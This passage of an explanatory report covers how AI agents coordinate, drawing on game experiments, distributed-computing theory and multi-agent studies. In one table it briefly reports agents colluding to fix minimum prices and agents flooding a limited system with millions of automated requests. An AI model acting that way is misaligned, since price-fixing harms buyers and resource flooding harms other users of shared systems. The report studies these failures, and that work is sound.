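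Greater ability can therefore shorten the learning period, provided both agents think of the same method. But the outcome of their first encounter still depends on chance, and some tasks allow only one attempt. Two self-driving cars that swerve into each other, for example, have already crashed by the time each learns which side the other prefers.

### Language models with unfamiliar partners

Unlike the trained agents in these experiments, language models have common names to use, because they read a description of the task in ordinary words and have learned many human conventions. Hayler and colleagues tested whether this is enough for them to coordinate in nine small games: Cat and Dog, two ten-round versions of it, two versions of the card game Tiny Hanabi, a repeated lever game, a game of choosing a cell in a reward grid, and two navigation games in which the players must take different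 roles.

The models played in two ways. A text agent reads the situation and picks an action each turn. A code agent writes a program in advance with a complete policy for both players. The researchers explained to the models that they would be judged with independently produced partners and told them to aim for a high score in that test. They asked five models for code: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2. The table gives average scores in five of the games, along with the score that a pair can guarantee by avoiding arbitrary signals:

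| Game | Both halves from one program | Programs from the same model | Programs from different models | Safe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 9.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 | 5 |
| Ten rounds | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 | 50 |
| Ten rounds, hidden signals | 73.4 | 54.8 | 51.2 | 50 |
| Tiny Hanabi, original | 9.5 | 7.4 | 6.5 | 8 |
| Tiny Hanabi, symmetrical | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 8 |

In Cat and Dog, programs from different models scored zero or less in about half of their games. They fell 10.5 points short of the best possible score. By the accounting used for trained agents, 5 of those points were due to the lack of an agreed code and 5.5 to mistakes. The mistakes are surprising because the models often identified the safe option, which was to remove the wall. They rejected it because it lost 5 points, and gambled on the light instead.

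Text agents did poorly in Cat and Dog too. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, acknowledged in its written reasoning that neither code was inherently preferable, but still chose "on" for cat as the usual choice. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took "on" to mean dog because it thought a light was a natural warning, and it didn't consider bailing out. Code agents often relied on alphabetical order, which also led to conflicting answers. Some put "cat" before "dog" and mistakenly put "on" before "off" alphabetically, so they matched "on" with cat. Others treated the switch as a binary digit, with off as 0 and on as 1, and matched "off" with cat. Each argument looks reasonable, and longer reasoning can produce more of them without showing which one the partner has chosen.

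In a later test with text agents, Hayler and colleagues paired Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 with one another. Pairings of different models averaged about 2.9, better than the programs' scores but still below the safe 5. Each pairing played only five games, so the scores for individual pairs are very uncertain.

### Stronger models and longer reasoning

Two small models found the safe policy in Cat and Dog that several much larger ones missed. Qwen3-14B, with about 14 billion parameters, and OLMo-3-32B-Think, with about 32 billion, usually removed the wall as Alice and bailed out as Bob if they saw only the light. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, with about a trillion parameters, and Grok 4.1 Fast turned the light on no matter which animal they saw, so Bob could learn nothing from it even if he knew the code. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 when it played both roles.

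Hayler and colleagues then varied how much reasoning the models did before acting. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.2 with low effort to 0.9 with high effort. Grok 4.1 Fast's score went from 1.2 to −0.8 and then 0.4, but these differences could be due to chance. The researchers found that more reasoning made both models more likely to imagine a shared convention and assume that their partner would follow it.

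Newer models moved the other way. The researchers prompted each of them repeatedly as Alice and recorded how often it removed the wall:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

In the remaining cases they used the light. If Bob always guesses and reads the signal correctly half the time, using the light scores 0 on average and removing the wall scores 5. The expected score at high effort is then 3.7 for Claude Opus 5, about 2.5 for Grok 4.5 and about 0.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

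The large rise for Claude Opus 5 shows that more reasoning can help a model recognize that it shares no code with its partner. But GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of cases, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a much more capable model, did so far less often. Gemini may have improved between versions. Gemini 3 Pro relied on the light, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, playing Alice in the later test, scored exactly 5 in all 20 of its games, which is possible only by removing the wall. Results from one game can't establish a general trend, but they suggest that this mistake doesn't disappear automatically as models improve.

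### Wording as help and hindrance

Agents built separately can use names to agree on a convention. In the symmetrical version of Tiny Hanabi, each player receives a card numbered 1 or 2. The first player then picks A, B or C, and the second sees this choice but not the first player's card. Choosing B guarantees 8 points if the second player responds sensibly. The first player can instead use A and C to signal the two cards, which earns 10 points if both players use the same code. Without names, separately built agents would have no way to choose between the two possible codes, so their best choice would be B. The language models nearly all matched A with 1 and C with 2 because A comes before C and 1 comes before 2, and programs from different models averaged 9.5 points.

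The same habit hurt performance in the original version of the game, where the code that is best under the rewards reverses alphabetical order, using A for card 2 and C for card 1. Some programs followed the rewards and others followed the alphabet. Programs from different models averaged 6.5, less than the safe score of 8. Traditional methods that ignore names don't have this problem. Hayler and colleagues found a similar split in a game where one lever paid slightly more than the others and another was marked with a big red arrow. Either feature could have served as a focal point, but Claude Opus 4.5 followed the arrow in all six of its runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff.

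Focal points that depend on words can also change with the language. "Cat" comes before "dog" alphabetically, but the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat), so an alphabetical code reverses if one agent reads its instructions in German. The models also behaved differently when Hayler and colleagues reworded the game's description without changing the payoffs. When they replaced "on" and "off" with a red light and a blue light, GPT models removed the wall more often, but Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed it less often. Qwen3-14B also became more inclined to bail out as Alice, and a German translation strengthened this tendency.

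Text agents did much better when the meaning of the words pointed to one answer. In the game Hint-Guess, one player shows a card from their hand to indicate a target card in the other player's hand. If no card matches the target, the player may have to show one that resembles it, or one that rules out the alternatives. Four models from different companies each played with the others. They chose the hint a person would choose in every test that involved only matching, only similarity or only exclusion, and in 94% of tests that combined similarity with exclusion. The code agents did poorly because they defaulted to alphabetical order or the position of the cards.

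### Shared written principles

Developers could give their agents the same general advice without agreeing on a plan for any particular task. Hayler and colleagues call such advice a coordination-friendly definition. Their handwritten version tells an agent to avoid signals it could swap for equivalent ones and divisions of roles it could reverse. With this advice, text agents from all four companies in the later Cat and Dog test scored exactly 5 in every pairing. When the agents were instead given examples of good play from three other games, the average score for pairs of different models rose from 2.9 to about 4.8, but some pairings still had negative scores.

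The advice made agents too cautious in games where they could learn from experience. In the ten-round version of Cat and Dog, strangers who use the first round to establish a code can expect 90 points. In the version with hidden signals, Alice presses a button without knowing which signal Bob will see, so only the results can teach them the code. The table shows the average score when one model played both roles:

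| Game | Model | Without the advice | With the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.8 | 5.0 |
| Cat and Dog | GPT-5.2 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Ten rounds | Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.8 | 50.0 |
| Ten rounds | GPT-5.2 | 82.7 | 50.0 |
| Ten rounds, hidden signals | Grok 4.1 Fast | 82.0 | 49.6 |
| Ten rounds, hidden signals | GPT-5.2 | 77.0 | 49.9 |

With the advice, the models gave up points for certainty in every round and never established a code. Hayler and colleagues consider this better than relying on arbitrary signals that can fail disastrously, but in the ten-round game, Grok 4.1 Fast gave up about 46 points to eliminate a failure rate of only 4%.

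The advice helped code agents less. When programs from different models played Cat and Dog, it raised their average score from −0.5 to 4.5. But in symmetrical Tiny Hanabi it lowered the average from 9.5 to 7.1, because it discouraged the alphabetical code that nearly all the programs had been using successfully.

Hayler and colleagues also had a language model write and revise the advice, keeping the versions that improved coordination in Cat and Dog and one of the navigation games. The resulting advice was about two thirds shorter than the handwritten version, with an instruction to prefer actions that make sense under several plausible interpretations by the partner. As a text agent, Grok 4.1 Fast did better with this advice than with the handwritten version, and programs from different models made modest gains. Neither version improved the text agents' scores in a small form of Hanabi.

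### Evidence from Hanabi that strength helps

The full game of Hanabi gives the optimistic view more support. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), discussed by Hayler and colleagues, tested language models on Hanabi and found that teams of different models scored higher when the models were stronger. The best agents averaged around 15 of 25 points, with help from software that worked out some of the deductions. They also kept their points after losing all their lives, whereas most earlier research on zero-shot coordination scores such games as zero. Even so, they scored well below experienced people, who score over 20, and the best specially trained agents, which score over 24 with partners they hadn't trained with.

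This finding is compatible with the mixed results in Cat and Dog. A Hanabi player has to remember hints, infer what its partner knows and plan over dozens of turns. A stronger model can gain many points by doing these things better, even if it is no better at recognising when it lacks a shared convention. Cat and Dog requires so little memory and planning that a model has almost no way to score higher except by getting better at recognising this.

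In Hayler and colleagues' own small Hanabi game, with three colours and three ranks, smaller models scored lower, as one would expect if ability matters, but most failures came from mismatched conventions. Often the player who received a hint assumed that every hinted card was meant to be played, a convention that Hanabi players call the Good Touch Principle, but the player who gave the hint wasn't following it. A model may know the principle without knowing whether its partner is using it.

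In 2020, Hu and colleagues' self-play Hanabi agents already scored 24 with their training partners but only 2.5 with strangers. Scores with strangers have since passed 24 because researchers developed training methods that discourage arbitrary conventions. This history suggests that better scores with training partners did not close the gap.

### What greater ability can remove

A more capable agent can avoid the mistake of assuming a shared convention that doesn't exist. In Cat and Dog, correcting this mistake would raise strangers' score from roughly zero to 5. To gain the other 5 points, they need common labels, similar training, earlier contact or a published standard.

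Agents trained in similar ways can share a convention that no one intended, and further training can remove it. Hammond and colleagues simulated encounters in which two cars had to make way for an emergency vehicle. Both cars used versions of GPT-3.5, with a separate model describing the scene for them. Without special training, they failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations. The researchers then trained one on American rules, which required it to move right, and the other on Indian rules, which required it to move left. This pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations.

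GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so these failure rates are weak evidence of how often current agents would fail. The experiment also gave the cars opposing rules on purpose. But each car was following the rule it had learned, and following it more skilfully would not have made the two rules compatible. A more capable driver might recognise the other's habits and adapt, but if both adapted at once, they would swap sides and block the road again.

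A published standard solves the problem for the cases it covers. In Cat and Dog, a sentence stating that "on" means cat would raise the score of two strangers who make no mistakes from 5 points to 10, but it wouldn't help if the next animal were a rabbit. Broad principles such as Hayler and colleagues' advice apply to more situations, but they can only help agents avoid arbitrary choices or settle them through experience. If agents must get such a choice right the first time, someone has to make it for them in advance.

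## When every agent is a copy of the same model

Copies of one model seem less likely than separately built agents to follow conflicting conventions, because they had the same training and so probably have the same tendencies. If they all tend to keep left, two that meet on the unmarked road can pass each other. But if they all tend to give way, two that meet at a passage with room for only one car will both wait.

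### Matching and differing

The drivers on the road have to make the same choice, while those at the passage have to make different ones. Suppose two copies choose independently, and each picks option *j* with probability *p*ⱼ. They match with probability Σ*p*ⱼ² and differ with probability 1 − Σ*p*ⱼ², so any habit that raises the chance of matching lowers the chance of differing by the same amount. If there are two options and each copy picks the first 90% of the time, they match with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. Matching that often helps on the road, but at the passage they get stuck whenever they match.

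When two copies of a model choose between two options and have nothing to tell them apart, they choose differently at most half the time. They reach that rate if each tosses a fair coin. Cars from two different companies might do better by luck, if one company's cars always go first and the other's always wait.

*B* is the best score the agents can get with a joint policy agreed beforehand. That policy can contain a different rule for each agent, so *B* assumes that each agent knows which rule is its own. Copies without labels must all follow the same rule, and for some tasks no single rule achieves *B*.

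### Why identical agents cannot choose a leader

In 1980 the computer scientist Dana Angluin proved that in networks with certain symmetries, no deterministic method can elect a leader. A deterministic method always produces the same result from the same inputs. *Revisiting the Role of Coverings in Anonymous Networks* (2021) credits her with starting the study of what is impossible in anonymous networks, whose members have no names or numbers.

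Suppose 30 agents are arranged in a ring, run the same program, start in the same state and act in step. In the first round they all send the same messages to their neighbours, so they all receive the same messages and compute the same new state. They therefore start the second round in identical states and, by induction, every later round too. As *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) explains, if one agent declares itself leader, every equivalent agent does the same.

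More intelligence doesn't help copies divide up work, because identical reasoning from identical inputs leads to identical actions. Suppose each agent plans to take the first job on a list, realises that the others will do the same, and switches to the second. They then all choose the second job, and if they all reason one step further, they all switch to the third.

The theorem applies only when the agents' situations are symmetric. In a star-shaped network, the agent at the centre has more neighbours than the others, so it can lead. Differences in timing can also distinguish agents, but a deterministic method can't rely on them because the agents might happen to act at the same time.

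The agents can overcome this obstacle by choosing at random. Suppose each of 30 agents volunteers with probability 1/30 in every round, and a lone volunteer becomes the leader. The probability that exactly one volunteers in a given round is (29/30)²⁹, or about 37%, and the chance that they still have no leader after ten rounds is below 1%. No fixed number of rounds is certain to be enough, since the agents' random choices could keep coming out the same.

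The random choices must also be independent. *The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing* (Fraigniaud, Gelles and Lotker, 2021) studies agents that may share sources of random numbers. Agents that communicate only through a common board can eventually elect a leader only if at least one of them has a source to itself. Two agents with the same random numbers always post the same things, so neither can be singled out as leader.

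Private channels between agents make the condition easier to meet. Suppose two agents share one source and three share another. Each of the two can pair off with one of the three, leaving one unpaired agent to lead. This method works however the channels are numbered, as long as the group sizes have no common divisor above 1. Groups of two and four share the divisor 2, so the method may leave no agent unpaired.

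Shared randomness also occurs by accident. Fraigniaud and colleagues cite a finding that more than 250,000 supposedly independent devices had generated the same "random" keys for secure remote login.

### Thirty agents and thirty jobs

Suppose 30 copies face 30 equally valuable jobs. Each agent has time for one, and the team earns a point for every job that at least one agent does. The agents see the same list and must choose at the same time, without communicating.

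If 30 copies choosing among 30 jobs all follow the same deterministic rule, they all take the same job and earn 1 point. If each picks at random, any one agent misses a given job with probability 29/30, so all 30 miss it with probability (29/30)³⁰, or about 36%. The team then completes 30 × (1 − (29/30)³⁰) jobs on average, or about 19. If nothing distinguishes the copies, no other rule they all follow does better on average, because favouring some jobs increases duplication. If the agents are numbered from 1 to 30 and each takes the job with its own number, they complete all 30.

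A shared list that accepts only the first claim on each job also works well, because it breaks every tie. If the agents without a job choose at random from the jobs still free, about 11 agents are left without one after the first round, about 4 after the second and about 1 after the third.

Agents can't always number themselves, because taking different numbers is the same problem as taking different jobs. According to *On The Smallest Grain of Salt to Get a Unique*, no deterministic method can do this in a network where some members have exactly the same view of their surroundings (spatial symmetry). Shared memory can make it simple, however. *The Processor Identity Problem* (1987) presents protocols by which *N* identical processors use shared memory to take different numbers from 0 to *N* − 1. The protocols let engineers at Princeton add or replace a processor without setting its address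 by hand.

### Conformity among Claude agents

Copies of a language model can behave very much alike, even though they are not strictly deterministic. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by the Frontier Red Team at Anthropic, which develops Claude, describes several cases. In an early version of a test where 30 agents built a computer game together, all of them started at the same time. Each had to name a git branch (a separate line of changes to shared code), and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop".

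Two agents picked at random from this group would have chosen the same name at least 35% of the time, although they could have typed almost anything. That would be impressive for strangers trying to match. But if the agents had been choosing among 30 jobs, with 18 picking the same job and the other 12 spread at random over the rest, they would have completed about 11 jobs, compared with about 19 if they had all chosen at random.

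Only some of the cases involve a common interest:

| Test | What the agents did | Common interest? |
|---|---|---|
| Building a game together | 18 of 30 chose the same branch name | Yes |
| Working together while each creates "something impressive" | Over half built one of two kinds of program | Partly, since each had its own project |
| Writing and criticising short stories | Several, in several runs, gave their first story the same title | Unclear, since there was no joint score |
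| Managing job queues on a system with limited capacity | They flooded the system with requests | Only if they valued one another's jobs equally |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other | All betrayed one another at the same time | No |
| Selling the same goods at competing prices | They agreed on minimum prices by the third round | No |

In the queue test, agents that had no other way to coordinate wrote background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. One run had 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs. Many requests were probably repeats, so these figures exaggerate how much work the agents lost. The test resembles Manheim's model of agents that bid too much for a fixed resource. It would be a clear case of miscoordination if all the agents wanted only to finish as many jobs as possible.

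Although the agents that built something impressive could talk to one another, over half made either a ray tracer, which draws images by tracing rays of light, or a compiler that could compile its own code. Agents with similar projects also ran into similar failures, which is another drawback of using copies. If three agents each make the wrong decision 10% of the time, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time when their errors are independent, but 10% of the time when they always make the same errors.

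Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude models. It still expects agents facing the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

### Games that require different roles

Hayler and colleagues use two games to test whether language models can divide roles. In Narrow Tunnel, two players start at opposite ends of a row of five tiles and have to swap places. The middle tile holds only one player, so one must wait while the other passes. In Brittle Bridge, both players start on the same side of a five-tile bridge, which collapses if both are on it for more than one turn in a row. They lose 1 point a turn until both have finished, and 1,000 points if the bridge collapses.

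The table gives the average scores of code agents when the two players' halves come from separately written programs:

| Model | Bridge, same model | Bridge, different models | Tunnel, same model | Tunnel, different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −9.0 | −172.5 | −5.2 | −17.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −12.8 | −24.5 | −5.7 | −13.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −10.0 | −120.7 | −5.0 | −17.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −11.9 | −146.7 | −68.3 | −34.8 |
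| DeepSeek V3.2 | −388.0 | −269.8 | −36.8 | −26.9 |

In the bridge game, four of the five models did much better with programs from the same model, even though the game requires the players to act differently from each other. Numbering the players made this possible. One of Grok's programs always sent player 0 first, and a second program with the same rule coordinates with it perfectly. Agents with labels can divide roles by agreeing on what each label means, and copies are often good at agreeing.

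Copies of the same model don't always agree. In the tunnel, the two most common rules gave priority to the player on the left or the player on the right. Programs written by Claude Opus 4.5 clashed with one another more than with other models' programs. But each same-model score comes from only three pairs of programs, so a single clash changes it a lot.

GPT-5.2 lost the fewest points on the bridge when playing with other models, perhaps because it used randomness. In one of its programs, players who both stepped onto the bridge waited for random lengths of time before trying again. A program by DeepSeek V3.2 instead chose as leader the player whose past moves came first alphabetically, which can't determine a leader when the players have made the same moves.

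Copies can also get stuck when the goal is to match. In a third game, two players repeatedly choose among five identical levers and score a point whenever they pull the same one. Each player has a private numbering of the levers but can see which lever the other pulled. After a mismatch, one player should switch to the other's lever while the other stays put. One program written by DeepSeek V3.2 always copied the partner's last choice. Two copies of this program keep swapping levers after a mismatch, so they score nothing unless they match by luck in the first round, and they average 2 points over ten rounds. If each player tossed a coin after a mismatch to decide whether to switch, they would average about 8.4 points. If they knew which of them should switch, they would average 9.2.

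Across the five models in this game, programs averaged about 4.6 points when paired with themselves and about 5.5 when paired with programs from different models. Hayler and colleagues point to a program by Claude Opus 4.5 that scored poorly with itself but well with DeepSeek's program.

The written advice that made agents play safe in Cat and Dog is less suitable for dividing roles, because it tells them to avoid any division they could reverse. When Grok 4.1 Fast played both sides of Brittle Bridge turn by turn, the advice raised its average score from about −150 to −16 because the bridge stopped collapsing. But the share of games that scored −20 or worse rose from 14% to 30%, as the players waited for each other to go first.

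### When a model knows that its partner is a copy

Hammond and colleagues suggested that agents from the same base model might find it easier to reason about one another. Hayler and colleagues tested a strong form of this idea in Cat and Dog, a matching game in which Alice and Bob need the same code for the light. They told each model that its partner was an identical copy of itself in the other role. A model that consistently saw one code as natural could then use the light safely and score 10.

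Most of the models tested got worse. As Alice, GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall in about 75% of cases to about 5%. In the remaining cases, it turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob couldn't tell which it was. If Bob always guesses, the expected score falls from about 3.75 to 0.25. When they saw a dog, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think went from removing the wall over 95% of the time to around 50%.

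The models apparently assumed that copies would share a code without checking that they had one. Two copies give the same answer to the same question, but Alice and Bob face different questions, because one must decide how to send a message and the other how to read it. To benefit from being copies, both must first work out which code any copy would choose in either role, and then use that code. Gemini 3 Pro did coordinate with itself in the ordinary version of the game, because it consistently used "on" for cat.

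### How cheap the remedy is

Real agents rarely satisfy the assumptions of Angluin's theorem. They have different account names, start times, random seeds and conversation histories. A developer who foresees a clash can also easily number the agents. In the test with branch names, telling each agent to include its number in the name would have prevented every duplicate.

Agents can sometimes divide work themselves. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt to look for security flaws in 15 software projects, and a forum where they could talk. Some built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Independent agents that were assigned sections of the code in advance found about as many flaws per unit of computation in the parts that both methods covered.

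A difference between agents, such as a number assigned to each, helps them coordinate only if they all use it in the same way. If one copy lets the lower number go first and another lets the higher number go first, numbering has only replaced one convention they must agree on with another. Each agent must also know that others are working, or it will have no reason to check its number.

A company that runs a team of agents can easily meet these requirements by putting the rule in every agent's instructions. This is harder when thousands of customers separately run the same model, because each customer sees one agent behaving sensibly and nobody is responsible for numbering all the agents.

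### Whether better models become more alike

Greater ability can make copies choose more alike when one option is best for each agent acting alone. Suppose two agents can each do one of two jobs, worth 10 and 9 points, and the team gets nothing extra if both do the same job. Agents that pick at random average 14.25 points, because they choose different jobs half the time. If each agent identifies the better job 90% of the time and takes it, the average falls to about 11.6. If both always identify the better job and take it, they score 10.

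An agent that also thinks about its partner will randomise, but the best random rule averages only about 14.3. With an agreed rule about who takes which job, the pair scores 19. Greater ability therefore helps most if it leads agents to look for something that distinguishes them and agree on how to use it.

Existing evidence doesn't show which effect is stronger. Anthropic does not compare older and newer models on conformity. In its software tests, newer models clashed less over shared code, but some did so mainly by keeping to their own files. Even leading models vary widely in how similar their separately written programs are. Among the programs Hayler and colleagues collected for Cat and Dog, those by Gemini 3 Pro always used compatible codes and averaged 10 points with one another, while those by Claude Opus 4.5 averaged −7.5.

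## Experiments across stronger and weaker models

Agents whose habits clash can often resolve the conflict if they can talk before they act. The optimistic argument's prediction, that stronger models should lose less by working as a team, is therefore clearest for agents that have the same stated goal and can message one another. Since 2025, several research groups have tested this prediction by giving the same joint task to different language models.

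A team can score low without miscoordinating, because its agents may be too weak to do the work or may not really pursue the goal in their instructions. So most of the experiments include a solo test, in which one agent gets all the information and does the whole job. If it succeeds where a team running on the same model fails, the model has the necessary skill, and the loss comes from working together. The solo score is a rough estimate of *P*, the pooled-information score, for agents of that ability. Further tests are needed to tell whether the team members clashed or wanted different things.

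### Pooling private facts

In a hidden-profile task, the facts everyone knows favour the wrong choice, and the facts only one member knows favour the right one. Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates. All four know three good points about the first candidate, and each knows one good point about the second that the others don't. Each agent knows three points for the first candidate and one for the second, but together they know four for the second. If the agents discuss only what they all know, they choose the wrong person.

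Anthropic ran 400 discussions of this kind for each of several Claude models, covering decisions about hiring, investment and buying property. Groups of four running on Mythos 5 chose the right option about 85% of the time. Groups running on other models were right 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. The weaker groups failed because their members either withheld their private facts or gave way once the others seemed to agree. Lack of reasoning ability wasn't the cause, since single agents with all the facts were right nearly every time.

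Working as a group lowered the score by 64 points or more for the other models and by about 15 for Mythos 5. This is the strongest evidence in these experiments that miscoordination shrinks as models become more capable, because the task stays the same, the agents can talk freely and the solo score hardly changes. But nearly all of the improvement comes from one model. Its developers may have changed something specific in its training, and one large drop isn't enough to predict how the loss will change with the next model.

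A group could also do well on this task by believing any member who disagrees, which would make it easy to deceive. Another of Anthropic's tests suggests that this doesn't explain the result. In that test, a single agent made decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5's stayed near 0.85. Mythos 5 was therefore better both at listening to a lone truthful member and at discounting a lone liar.

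*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on a task that split information differently. Two agents each received a map of the same six-by-six maze with about half the squares hidden, but the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move and could describe the maze however they liked. A pair scored 1 for reaching the goal and part of a point for getting closer, so a pair that stopped two steps short on an eight-step route scored 0.75.

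Davidson and colleagues also ran two solo tests. When one agent saw the whole maze, about half of the models solved it nearly every time. When one agent received both half-maps, about a third of the models did significantly worse, which shows that combining the maps is difficult for some. Nearly all the models did worse again when each half-map went to a separate copy of the model, and only this last drop comes from having to work with another agent.

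Larger models and those that reason at length before answering generally did better in pairs, but Grok 3 and Kimi K2 both did worse than the smaller Grok 3 mini. Performance dropped especially sharply for distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate large ones. GPT-5 nano, for example, did far worse than GPT-5.

Some pairs failed because the two agents used the same words to mean different things. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, the first agent gave positions as row and column, and the second read them as column and row. Neither noticed the mismatch immediately because the start, (1, 1), and the goal, (5, 5), are the same in either order.

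OpenAI's o3 often prevented this problem in its opening message by setting out a coordinate system, stating the starting position and asking for the missing squares. GPT-4.1 mini could also solve mazes alone, but the opening message that Davidson and colleagues reproduce from it explained only the map's symbols. When o3 wrote just the first message and two copies of a weaker model continued from there, the result improved substantially. o3 had seen only half the maze at that point, so it couldn't have told them the route. Its message gave the weaker agents a convention that they could follow but had not set up themselves.

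Speaking order also mattered. Pairs of o3 and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 began and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini began, because o3 tended to copy its partner's looser style. A strong agent that joins late can therefore adopt a poor convention instead of replacing it. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and mazes of this size leave out much of what makes real teamwork hard.

### Writing software together

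Agents that write software together need to do more than exchange facts, because each keeps changing code that the others depend on. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) contains 652 tasks built from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents had to add different features to their own copies of the code. A program then merged their changes and tested both features. Experienced programmers had confirmed that the features could work together, but the programmers' own separate solutions would have conflicted in 77% of tasks, so the agents usually had to coordinate.

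Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents each succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the success rate of one agent that had to add both features. The success rates of two smaller Qwen models fell less when they worked in pairs, but these models also succeeded much less often alone. If a model usually can't write the code by itself, its success rate can't fall much further, so the smaller drop doesn't show that miscoordination grows with ability. For example, if working in pairs halved every model's success rate, a model that succeeds 50% of the time alone would lose 25 percentage points, and one that succeeds 10% of the time would lose 5.

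The ability to talk didn't significantly raise any model's success rate. Agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, which reduced conflicting edits for four of the five models. Pairs that exchanged a plan at the start had conflicts in 29% of cases, compared with 52% for those that didn't. But agents often agreed on who would edit which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, they divided the lines successfully but still failed because they had never discussed which values their code should use.

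Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failures and assigned each a main cause:

- In 42%, an agent had heard its partner's plan but acted as if the partner wouldn't carry it out.
- In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised.
- In 26%, the agents failed to exchange the necessary information, for instance because a question went unanswered.

The first cause is surprising, since the agent had the information it needed. Khatua and colleagues suggest that developers train models to distrust claims they can't check, which is sensible with users but unhelpful when a partner describes work in a copy of the code that the agent can't see. They didn't test this hypothesis.

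Anthropic studied much larger teams and newer models. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. They shared a forum and a store of code. To add work to the main version, an agent opened a pull request, a proposal that the team can merge or reject. The results differed sharply between models:

| Model | Merging proposed changes | Working on the same files |
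|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Poor, and worse in larger swarms | Agents wrote to the same files, but their changes often conflicted |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Good | Agents mostly kept to their own files |
| Sonnet 5 | Good | Agents shared files much more |

With 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 swarm opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 swarm opened 980, and most were still open at the end. To measure how much agents shared files, Anthropic calculated what proportion of each agent's files other agents had written, giving more weight to files in which the agent had written more. For example, an agent that wrote 90 of the 100 lines in one file and 10 of the 100 in another would score 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The score is low because most of the agent's work is in a file that other agents barely contributed to.

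Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents worked in separate files, which Anthropic regards as a way of avoiding cooperation. That may be too harsh, since Khatua and colleagues found that dividing up files or lines was one of the habits that distinguished successful pairs. But separate files can still contain incompatible ideas, and a high rate of merging doesn't mean that the parts work together. All the swarms produced bad games, which ran at the wrong speed for people and had unreadable controls. The agents' way of working improved between generations, but their games did not visibly improve. Anthropic attributes part of this to the models' poor taste in games, which is a lack of skill rather than miscoordination.

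The swarms also received three kinds of instructions. Some agents could form their own teams, some had to form teams for particular jobs such as programming or testing, and some took orders from an agent acting as chief executive. The differences between models were much larger than the differences between these arrangements. This suggests that appointing a leader is not enough, though a better-designed organisation might still work.

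In Anthropic's search for security flaws, a swarm of Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws and a swarm of Opus 4.8 agents found 41. Greater skill could explain this gap without better coordination. One agent's failure to find a flaw doesn't spoil another's work, so a stronger model would find more even if its agents ignored one another.

### Larger teams

Adding agents makes coordination harder for most of the models in these studies. On 46 of Khatua and colleagues' tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is inevitable if each new agent adds a feature that has to work. If each feature worked independently with the same probability, that probability would be √0.686, or about 83%, and success would fall to 57% with three agents and 47% with four. The actual decline was steeper, which is consistent with extra agents also interfering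 with one another.

If instead each pair of agents had an independent chance of clashing, success would fall even faster. Three agents form three pairs and four form six, so the success rates would be 0.686³ (32%) and 0.686⁶ (10%). The actual rates lie between this prediction and the previous one. The number of possible clashes seems to grow faster than the number of agents, but not every pair is equally likely to clash.

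In Anthropic's experiment too, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 merged a much smaller share of their work as the swarm grew from 10 to 80 agents. The share fell less for the newer models, so a swarm size that is too large for one generation may be manageable for the next.

### When helping costs nothing

Agents may also share a stated goal but not act on it. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) designed a game in which agents lost nothing by helping and the best strategy was obvious. Ten copies of a model played for 20 rounds. Each agent had two tasks at a time, each requiring four pieces of information, and a public directory listed which agents held each piece. An agent could ask for a piece, send one to another agent while keeping a copy, or submit a finished task. Every agent was instructed to maximise the group's total revenue.

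An agent can ask for what it needs in one round and submit the task in the next. Ten agents with two tasks each should therefore finish 20 tasks every two rounds, or about 200 in the whole game. A simple program finished 204 tasks by always asking, sharing and submitting. Yadav and colleagues compared eight models from 2025 or earlier with this program.

They also ran two versions in which software did part of the work. With automated requests, the system asked for every missing piece on the agents' behalf, so that a low score would point to agents that didn't share. With automated fulfilment, the system granted every request, so that a low score would point to agents that didn't ask for the right pieces or submit their tasks. The table gives tasks completed as a percentage of the simple program's total:

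| Model | Agents do everything | Automated requests | Automated fulfilment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
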